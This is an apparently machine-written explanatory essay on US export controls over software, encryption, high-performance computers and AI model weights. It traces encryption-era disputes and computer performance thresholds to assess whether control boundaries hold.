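# Export controls on AI models, code and software: which boundaries hold

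## How export law treats software, technical data and AI models

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or information leave the country or reach foreign persons. States use them for weapons and for dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses, such as machine tools, fast computers and encryption. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and China moved to extend them to AI models. These laws are difficult to apply to a model because it involves a very large file of numbers, the code that runs it, the chips it runs on and its developers' knowledge of how to make another. Most users receive none of these, only answers to their questions sent from the developer's computers.

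Most export-control vocabulary comes from American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items. The State Department regulates weapons and their technical data separately under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). About forty countries also agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each then writes the lists into its own law.

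### How a control is built

The EAR cover far more items than they restrict. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out their scope, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it is now), is a foreign product with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 10 or 25 per cent by value, depending on the destination), or is one of certain foreign products made with US technology. That includes nearly everything in an American shop. But an exporter needs a licence only where BIS has written a requirement for one, which it has mostly done in the Commerce Control List. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and an exporter can send it to most places without a licence.

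Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read one. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories. The A stands for equipment and components, while other entries use B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits show the reason for control. Numbers from 000 to 099 mean national security, 100 to 199 missile technology, and the 990s mainly anti-terrorism. The digits also help show whether the United States shares the control with other countries or imposes it alone.

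Export law defines "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a conversation.

The exporter then checks the reasons for control against the destination. BIS keeps a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X in a cell means that the exporter needs a licence. In a made-up example from BIS, an exporter is sending Chad a $10,000 item that falls under a fictional entry, 2A000. The entry lists national security and anti-terrorism as reasons for controlling the item. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but not under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. A licence exception is a standing permission with conditions. The exception for low-value shipments does not apply because this entry caps it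 at $5,000. The entry allows another exception, and the exporter must check its terms.

The controls described so far depend on what an item is and where it is going. In *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS training slides, Tongele, Johnson and colleagues describe end-use and end-user controls as "catch-all" controls, which require a licence because of who will receive an item or for what purpose, even if the item would not otherwise need one. They apply when the exporter knows of the forbidden use or user, or when BIS has informed the exporter of it. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-use and end-user controls and U.S. person controls*, they can also apply to EAR99 items, so ordinary laboratory glassware needs a licence if the seller knows that it will be used to make chemical weapons.

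BIS can notify the public of a licence requirement by adding a company to its Entity List, or notify a single exporter privately with an "is informed" letter. The letter names a transaction and states that the recipient now needs a licence for it. BIS can act quickly this way because it needs neither a new list entry nor a technical definition that a court or competitor could test in advance, but this also makes the letter hard for outsiders to check. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, examines one such letter, in which the Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models.

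Part 744 also restricts people directly. US persons may not support certain activities, even when no item subject to the EAR is transferred. These activities include chemical-weapons work anywhere and military intelligence in a list of countries that includes China and Russia. Tongele and colleagues give brokering and consulting as examples of such support. This matters for AI because it means the EAR already cover some services, though only for a short list of purposes.

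The foreign direct product rule, which BIS sets out in section 734.9, extends US jurisdiction to some foreign-made items. An item can qualify if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Most versions of the rule add a condition about the destination or the customer. A chip that a foreign factory makes for a foreign buyer can therefore need a US licence because of one machine on the production line.

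In January 2025 BIS wrote a version for AI, in which computing equipment takes the place of the factory. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* that a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) would fall under US jurisdiction if a developer abroad trained or fine-tuned them on certain chips or servers subject to the EAR. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the wider rule that included this provision, but the paragraph on model weights was still in the code in August 2026.

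### From a product to its software and know-how

A control on a product usually comes with controls on related software or technology. Entry 4A980 covers certain computers, and 4E980 covers the technology for developing, producing or using them. Entry 3A991 covers a range of electronic devices, and BIS pairs it with 3D991 for software "specially designed" for them and 3E991 for related technology. For one kind of telecommunications equipment, 5A001.f.1, the list has entries for the related software and technology, and also for software that supports that technology and technology that supports that software.

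A listed item brings related items onto the list only if BIS writes companion entries for them, and BIS can decline to. When it does write them, it usually includes one of two phrases that limit their scope.

The term "required" narrows the controls on technology, and sometimes on software. BIS's *Part 772*, the chapter of definitions, limits it to the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C get a producer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it past 400. Only D and E are required technology, even though the producer also needs A, B and C to build the faster product.

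This test is narrow, but under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to a lesser product. For example, technique D is still controlled when a firm uses it to make a 300 MHz device.

The term "specially designed" similarly helps determine which parts, accessories and software are controlled. Its definition broadly covers any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any part or software for use in or with a listed product. BIS then releases screws and washers, parts with the same function and fit as those already in production for uncontrolled products, items developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, and general-purpose items developed with no particular product in mind. Documents from the time of development must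 support any release that depends on what the developer intended.

BIS illustrates the catch with a garage-door opener. The opener sends a coded electrical signal that makes another device act, as does equipment for setting off explosives. The explosives entry still does not cover the opener, because the opener's range and encoding fall short of what a detonator needs.

"Specially designed" is narrower than "capable of" or "usable in", the phrases BIS uses in rules that come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among states on missile exports. Those phrases cover an item even if nobody configured it for the purpose. Any memory circuit built to military specification, for example, is "capable of" working in a missile's guidance system. If a control on AI chips came with an entry for software "specially designed" for them, it could well cover a code library that its maker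 wrote for one controlled chip, while a general framework (software for building and running models, such as PyTorch) would have a good claim to release. If the entry used "capable of" instead, it would cover the framework too.

### Export, deemed export and release

Section 734.13 defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file abroad counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American laboratory that shows a controlled design to a visiting Chinese engineer has, under this rule, exported the design to China. BIS explains in *Deemed Exports* that the rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected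 status, such as refugees.

Under section 734.15, inspection by a foreign person counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to them. A spoken or written exchange of either with a foreign person is also a release. Deemed exports exclude object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes and a person can hardly read. A foreign employee in Texas can therefore run a controlled program without a deemed export, provided that the source code is not revealed to them. Sending the same compiled program to Shanghai, however, is an ordinary export.

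BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to federal standards and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Under section 734.19, handing over a password or decryption key needs the same authorisation as handing over the contents, if the person doing it knows that an unauthorised release will follow. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights on a server in Ireland without exporting them, but could later commit a violation by emailing the key.

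### What the EAR leave out

Two exclusions matter more than the rest for software and AI.

Section 734.7 excludes "published" technology and software from the EAR. Unclassified material is published once the public can get it, with no restrictions on sharing it further, through a library, an open conference, a subscription open to anyone or a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author submits to a journal in the hope of publication. The general test does not depend on how dangerous the material might be. Instead, BIS makes exceptions for particular kinds of file. As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official online text, lists two such exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver.

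An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, therefore usually falls outside the EAR. But some developers attach conditions to the download, so WilmerHale treats each model's status as depending on the terms of its licence.

Section 734.8 covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Technology and software that arise from it are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish. Universities rely on this to employ foreign students without a licence for each one. Companies can rely on it too, but once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, BIS treats that result as subject to the EAR. An AI laboratory that published its training methods in 2019 but now keeps new ones secret has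 therefore brought the new ones under the EAR without any change in the law.

Smaller exclusions cover material in patents, catalogue courses at universities and some work on technical standards.

### The layers of an AI system

BIS's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes how developers make a model. They design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and write it as code. At this stage the output is mostly meaningless. They then feed in large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. For the most advanced models, this takes large clusters of specialised chips. Export law treats the components of this process as different kinds of items.

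| Layer | What it is | Place under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A physical good | Equipment entries; BIS has controlled advanced computing chips for some destinations since October 2022 |
| Frameworks | A file, usually open source | Software, but outside the EAR once published |
| Training code | A file, together with the know-how of the people who wrote it | Software or technology; subject to the EAR if secret |
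| Data | A file | Outside the EAR unless it amounts to technology or software, or if published |
| Weights | A file | Subject to the EAR unless published; the 2025 rule put the most advanced under technology |
| Hosted access | A service | No weights or code move to the user |

Chips are easier to control than software, technical data or AI models because they have serial numbers, they pass through customs, and only a few firms can make the best ones. Export law developed around physical goods like these.

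Training code is harder to control because the file contains only part of the relevant knowledge. At a leading laboratory, the settings, the failed experiments and the reasons behind both are partly in people's heads. Export law treats such knowledge as "technology", which includes what one engineer tells another. A control on training code would therefore cover office conversations as well as downloads, and an American laboratory with foreign staff would have to deal with the deemed-export rule every working day.

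Export controls do not cover most training data. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, and text collected from public websites has already been published. A private dataset of measurements on dangerous pathogens, for example, might be controlled if it counted as information necessary to develop a listed item.

Weights fit none of the older categories well. People cannot read them the way they read source code, and they do nothing until a program loads them. BIS describes AI models as software programs, but in 2025 it put weights under a new entry, 4E091, in group E, which is for technology. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so a company can export weights by showing them to its own foreign employee. If BIS had put weights in group D, which is for software, the company could have argued that they were closer to object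 code and therefore outside the rule.

BIS said it singled out weights because basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or are easier for a rival to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. That is fair for architectures, but less obviously true of the training code that leading laboratories now keep private. If that code is also scarce, the argument for controlling weights applies to it too.

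Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not the model file. Harvard Law Review reports that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. An open dispute began in 2026 over whether a model's answer can still count as a release.

### The claim to test

People who worry about export controls on AI often expect them to grow. The strong form of this view is that a control on one layer must spread to the next, and there is a sensible argument for it. If a government controls only the weights, a rival with the training code and enough chips can produce weights of its own. A rival with hosted access can use the model without the weights, or train a copy on its answers to millions of questions, which is called distillation. Each gap gives officials a reason to control one more layer, down to the tools that every programmer uses.

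The law does not require controls to spread from a product to related items. BIS writes each entry separately, and the terms "required" and "specially designed" limit the companion entries to items closely tied to the product. The exclusion for published material removes most general tools before either term applies. The January 2025 rule may also have left gaps, since it controlled chips and model weights but, according to WilmerHale, its new entry did not necessarily cover the architecture or ancillary code between them. If controls spread, it is because officials find the narrower rule inadequate and choose to widen it. Three decades of rules on encryption, computers, gun files, hacking tools, chip-design software and AI offer some evidence of whether they usually do.

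Judging those cases takes some working definitions.

- A boundary **held** if, years after the rule took effect, the same line still decided who needed a licence, officials had neither pushed it into a neighbouring layer nor retreated from it, and the people it aimed at had no easy way round. Changing a number, such as a speed threshold, does not count against it unless the changes come so often that the line has stopped meaning anything.
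- A boundary **overreached** if it caught work that its authors had no security reason to stop, and they or a court then narrowed, suspended or dropped it. Complaints from industry are not enough, because every control draws those.
- A boundary was **circumvented** if the people it aimed at got much the same capability by a route that the rule did not cover, such as a published copy, a foreign supplier or a rented computer. Smuggling is a different problem. It breaks the rule, and better enforcement might stop it without moving the line.

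More than one of these verdicts can apply to the same rule. For example, a rule can overreach against researchers at home while its targets abroad evade it. It is too early to say that the measures of 2025 and 2026 have "held"; at most, one can establish that a boundary has not failed so far.

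## Encryption software, 1991 to 2021

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies kept the subject largely to themselves until the 1970s. In 1991 encryption software was still on the US Munitions List with tanks and body armour, which made it subject to the State Department's arms export controls under the ITAR. By then banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too.

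In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, completed Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email and files. He gave it to friends, copies went onto the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993. The theory was that putting a program where foreigners can copy it counts as exporting it, which is a crime if the program is a munition and the exporter has no licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann, so no court tested the theory.

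### The book and the diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. Within three weeks the Department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a diskette with the same code on it, and the Department classed the diskette as a defence article. He appealed twice inside the Department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

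In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the Department puts on the Munitions List. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that officials were regulating what the diskette could do rather than the ideas on it, so the control had to pass only a moderate test. Karn objected that anyone abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey answered that whether the control was still worthwhile was a foreign-policy judgment for the President. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn had conceded that encrypting something takes more time and effort when starting from the printed page.

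That is true, but it is a weak basis for a boundary, because only one person abroad has to type or scan the code once. The resulting file is as good as the original, and everyone else can copy it for free.

### Key lengths and key recovery

An attacker can always try every possible key, so a cipher's strength depends partly on the number of possible keys, which doubles with each extra bit of key length. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under 13 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, which would take the same computer about 2,300 years. Officials could therefore allow the export of encryption with keys short enough for an intelligence agency to break.

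From 1992 the State Department let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape, whose browser was the most popular of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and colleagues, 1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

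President Clinton ordered a change in November 1996. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept military cryptography on the Munitions List and gave up the rest. The Commerce Department took it over on 30 December under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). (The bureau became BIS in 2002.)

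Under the new terms, 40-bit mass-market programs could get through a review in seven days. The government was also now using an export rule to change what companies built. Companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 only if they committed to "key recovery", which meant building products from which officials with legal authority could obtain the unscrambled text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. An exporter had to file a business plan explaining how it would develop or market such products, and the bureau renewed permission every six months if the exporter was meeting the plan's milestones.

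The move to Commerce did not bring encryption the normal treatment of civilian software. The Bureau of Export Administration withheld several of the usual releases:

- Encryption software stayed under the EAR even after its author had published it.
- Foreign products could not escape the rules by having only a small share of US encryption in them.
- Exporters could not argue that the same thing was on sale abroad.
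- Mass-market programs needed a review before they could benefit from the general mass-market release.

Officials also wrote a special definition of export that covered posting encryption software online unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Nobody had tested this theory of export against Zimmermann. The bureau justified treating encryption programs differently from other software by pointing to their "functional capacity" rather than any information in them. Printed source code remained exempt, though the bureau reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan.

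Key recovery never became standard, and 56-bit keys became too short to be secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine that cost it less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), published on December 31, ended the requirement for key-recovery plans for 56-bit products and eased sales of stronger products to some industries, such as insurance and health care.

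### Software with a slot for encryption

The control also spread to programs that could not encrypt anything. This began with the wording of the Munitions List, which, as Richey quotes it, covered cryptographic systems and their components, and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". This was a broad test, like "capable of" in the missile rules.

Officials also had a practical reason to read the entry broadly. A control on encryption modules alone would have been easy to evade. An American company could export a mail program with no encryption, only an interface for attaching an encryption module. The user could then download a strong module from a server in Finland, attach it, and have a product that no American official would have licensed. Officials therefore also treated the interface, usually called an "open cryptographic interface", as controlled.

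Developers then changed ordinary software to comply with the export controls. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written Kerberos, a system for logging in to computer networks. For export, it released a version called Bones, from which it had removed the encryption and every call to it. Microsoft still let encryption modules be added to Windows, but Windows would load only those that Microsoft had signed, and Microsoft checked export compliance before signing.

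Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, ran into the same problem with a program he called Snuffle. The government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this was absurd because encryption can be built from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to prove it. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition, even though its source code, according to Judge Fletcher (1999) in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, left out the hash function and could not encrypt until somebody supplied one.

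Export controls on encryption spread in the way people fear controls on AI will. They first covered a product, then an incomplete program, and then affected the design of operating systems and network tools. Officials chose each step to close an actual loophole left by the one before.

### Ways round the rule

The simplest way around the controls was to print the code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 PGP's developers printed the code of a new version in volumes totaling thousands of pages and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released the result as an international edition. The job took a few months. Officials had reserved the power to control scannable print but never used it.

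Others did not need American code. Programmers outside the United States did much of the work on the second version of PGP, released in 1992. Eric Young, an Australian, put encryption back into Bones to make eBones. He and Tim Hudson also wrote a free library for secure web connections that grew into OpenSSL, which American companies later depended on. Another Australian program, Fortify, restored full-strength encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser.

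In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. The count doesn't measure how many people used the products, and some were probably poor. Still, anyone abroad who was willing to look for strong encryption could get it, which makes this a clear case of circumvention.

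### Source code as speech

Bernstein had asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle. It told him he needed a licence for the source code, for instructions in English and for his academic paper. After he sued, it said the paper did not need one. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in May 1999.

Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, as mathematicians use equations, because it states a method most precisely. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, which American courts rarely permit. The licensing rules also lacked safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on any ground of national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once they had referred a case to the President, and no court could review the outcome. The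 government argued that code is different because it controls a machine. Fletcher answered that if any function at all removed protection, spoken commands to a computer would lose it too.

Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was closer to a tool than to an essay. He accepted that academics sometimes use it to express ideas, but argued that nearly everyone who downloads it wants to keep messages secret and has no interest in reading the code. He was surely right about most users, but he didn't fully answer the majority, which objected to a licensing system that also covered academics and gave officials unlimited discretion over them.

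Fletcher called the holding narrow. It covered source code as cryptographers use it, and she expressed no view on compiled object code. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court granted the government a rehearing and withdrew the opinion, then sent the case back in April 2000 because the regulations had changed. Bernstein's challenge ended in 2003 without an appeals ruling on the new rules.

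The ruling that still stands came from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997, Commerce officials told him that four of his five programs were controlled. They said he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He did not strike down the control, and wrote that courts should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest, that national security can outweigh speech, and that the lower court should consider the amended regulations first.

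These cases did not end the controls on encryption or put code beyond export law, though people often cite them as having done one or the other. The government rewrote its rules in 1996 and 2000 while lawsuits were pending, and each time the courts sent the cases back without a final answer. In later disputes over gun files and model weights, people again argued that code is beyond export law.

### The rule of January 2000

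The White House announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion. The litigation was probably one cause, but there were others. More than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, key recovery had failed to catch on, and American companies were losing sales to foreign ones.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect on 14 January and created three main ways to export encryption items.

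Licence exception ENC let companies export encryption products with keys of any length to any non-government customer once the bureau had reviewed the product. A company could ship if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of a complete request. Companies could also export "retail" products, such as operating systems and small office routers, to foreign governments.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to relax controls on ordinary consumer products with keys of up to 64 bits. Under this mass-market rule, such a product moved to a less restrictive entry on the control list after a review and needed neither a licence nor an exception.

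Licence exception TSU, for "technology and software unrestricted", covered source code that anyone could obtain, provided that the author did not charge a fee or royalty for commercial products made with it. The code needed no review, but the author had to send the bureau its web address or a copy by the time of export, a step officials estimated would take five minutes. They also said that posting code for anyone to download would not count as knowingly sending it to an embargoed country. This mattered to open-source projects, which cannot check who downloads their files.

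The same rule narrowed the control on slots by defining an open cryptographic interface as a mechanism "designed to allow" a customer to insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. The definition excluded interfaces with a fixed set of algorithms, and general programming interfaces that accept encryption among other functions but contain no encryption themselves. Officials also exempted publicly available source code from the special restriction on slots. An email program that accepts add-ons of any kind was therefore free of that restriction, as was an open-source program with a slot purely for encryption, once its author had sent the notice. A proprietary product with a purpose-built encryption slot was still restricted, and exporters could use ENC for it only to supply foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

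So officials kept the control on slots but narrowed it to exclude general software. The control now depended on what a program's maker had designed it to do, rather than on what the program could be made to do.

### The cost of export-grade encryption

Estimates made at the time of the cost to business vary a lot in quality. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. This was a projection of future sales, and the institute had already joined a brief on Bernstein's side. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that the paperwork for its main information collection on encryption took 692 hours a year. That figure leaves out lost sales and the cost of maintaining two versions of a product.

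*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) found that the export limits also weakened the encryption in products sold in the United States, since many companies preferred to ship one version everywhere. The report, which Fletcher cites, also recorded vendors' complaints that they had reason to keep quiet about the export control process because they were at the mercy of the officials who ran it.

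The best-documented harm came fifteen years after the January 2000 rule. In the 1990s web servers had to communicate with export versions of browsers, so programmers built weak options into the protocol for secure connections. These options used 512-bit keys for the first step, in which browser and server agree on a secret. Keys for this step need to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys, and 512 bits was the limit regulators had set for many exportable products. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak options, but many server operators never removed them.

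In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. It works as follows:

1. An attacker who sits between a browser and a server intercepts the browser's opening message and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server still supports this, so it sends a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
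4. The attacker breaks the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read or alter the traffic. Many servers reused the same weak key for long periods, so one break could serve for many connections.

When the researchers announced it, more than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply such a key.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack, Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so browsers without bugs were also vulnerable. The slow part of the attack depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. After a week of computation on the most common 512-bit prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that 7 per cent of the million most popular websites could be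 attacked this way.

Both teams showed that the attacks were practical but did not show that criminals or spies had used them. Software maintainers are also partly to blame because they had fifteen years to delete the old options. But the options existed only because of the export rules, and the people at risk in 2015 included Americans whom those rules had never restricted.

### Whether the controls bought time

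The controls could have helped intelligence agencies without keeping strong encryption from everyone. Agencies collect large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies dominated the markets for operating systems and browsers. If the standard product abroad was weak, most encrypted messages were weakly protected, even though a careful user could install PGP. Richey made a version of this argument when he wrote that without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have had more encryption products to choose from. The National Research Council was somewhat sympathetic to it and recommended that the government relax the controls progressively rather than abolish them at once. On this view, the controls gave agencies most of a decade to develop other methods.

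But the people officials named as the threat, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign militaries, had the strongest reasons to look beyond the standard product, and they could get PGP from 1991 on. The controls also probably do not account for all the traffic that stayed readable, because most websites did not encrypt ordinary pages until the 2010s, long after the rules had stopped being an obstacle.

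Outsiders cannot establish how much intelligence the delay was worth. In the order that moved encryption to Commerce, the President declared that questions about its availability abroad could not go before the public or the courts without revealing classified information. The Bureau of Export Administration then exempted encryption from the usual procedures for assessing foreign availability. The government may have had good evidence, but outsiders could not check it.

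The controls most plausibly delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by several years but did little to stop determined users. Whether they were worthwhile depends on their benefit, which is secret. The harms are easier to see, and some lasted much longer than the benefit could have.

### What is still controlled

After January 2000 officials mostly continued to loosen the controls. That October, the Bureau of Export Administration's second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of government customers for the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. BIS's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed the special limits on technical assistance because the ordinary controls on technology already covered it. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) added a note to the control list that released many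 products, such as games and household appliances, in which encryption only supports some other main function. Without the note, the control would have extended to nearly every device with a chip as the use of encryption spread.

The last large change came on 29 March 2021. Before then, published code that only called on encryption elsewhere often stayed under the EAR until its author emailed the government, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. BIS ended the email requirement for public source code and test versions, except those that use "non-standard cryptography", meaning methods that are neither published nor approved by a recognised standards body (Barnes Richardson, *BIS Eases Encryption Reporting and Self-Classification Requirements*, 2021). BIS also dropped reports on many mass-market products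 and, according to Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), let companies classify some others that had previously needed an official ruling.

The remaining controls apply to particular products and customers. BIS sets them out in *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the current text of the exception, and in a chart of licence requirements. Countries on a list of friendly countries are exempt from most of the restrictions, while embargoed countries cannot use the exception.

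| Item | Who still needs a licence |
|---|---|
| High-capacity network equipment | The more sensitive government users outside the friendly countries |
| Secret source code, customised encryption, quantum cryptography, network-penetration tools | Government users outside the friendly countries |
| Products for breaking encryption | Government users in any country |
| Open cryptographic interfaces | All users outside the friendly countries |

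For these products the company must also file a request that describes how the encryption works. A coordinator at Fort Meade, the National Security Agency's headquarters in Maryland, reviews the request. If BIS raises no objection within 30 days, the company can export to the customers that the exception covers. For most of the items in the table, it must then report its sales twice a year.

This line has stayed in roughly the same place since 2000, for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the encryption. Most companies can still make their sales, so they have little reason to fight the rule or move development abroad. The government learns how products work before they reach customers of interest, which is useful even when it blocks no sales. The licences still required cover things that a seller has to supply and support, such as a telecom network's routers or a system customised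 for a foreign ministry, though a ministry denied the customised system can still download OpenSSL.

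## Computers controlled by performance

Officials controlled encryption by a measurable property of the product, the length of its key, and they controlled computers by speed. They could not easily control computers by purpose, because a machine that simulates a nuclear explosion can also forecast the weather. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that controlling computers by speed was fairly simple before the 1990s. There were only a few supercomputers, American firms made nearly all of them, and in 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales.

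### A limit that rose a thousandfold

From 1991, American officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter could calculate this rating without running the machine. The exporter worked out how many operations each processor could complete in a second under ideal conditions, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, and combined the results for all the processors.

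From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the general limits before 1996 and the Tier 3 limits afterwards. Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date of the change | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
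| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

The limit rose because ordinary processors kept reaching it. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 limit.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how officials chose the limit for August 2000. The fastest mass-market processor then ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so the President set the limit at 28,000. A limit chosen this way follows the market and restricts only computers that are not yet widely sold.

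In 2002 officials set the control threshold at 190,000 MTOPS, which was higher than the market warranted. They justified this by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made such a server. Commerce had not checked the prediction, which came from the computer industry.

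No one knew what harm a faster computer would do, either. Congress had required the President to report on every military use of computers at each new performance level. According to GAO, his August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known uses. The researchers who did the underlying study acknowledged that they could not determine which countries were able to use such computers for military purposes.

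Some buyers broke the rules. For example, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre nearby.

### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a job among them. Each computer can fall below the limit, so the buyer needs no licence. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. An Indian computing centre on the US Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was "ineffective".

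A cluster was not always a good substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff who lacked a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made the control unworkable. GAO warned in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. Clusters probably made the control ineffective for work that divides into independent pieces, but weakened it less for problems whose parts must constantly exchange data.

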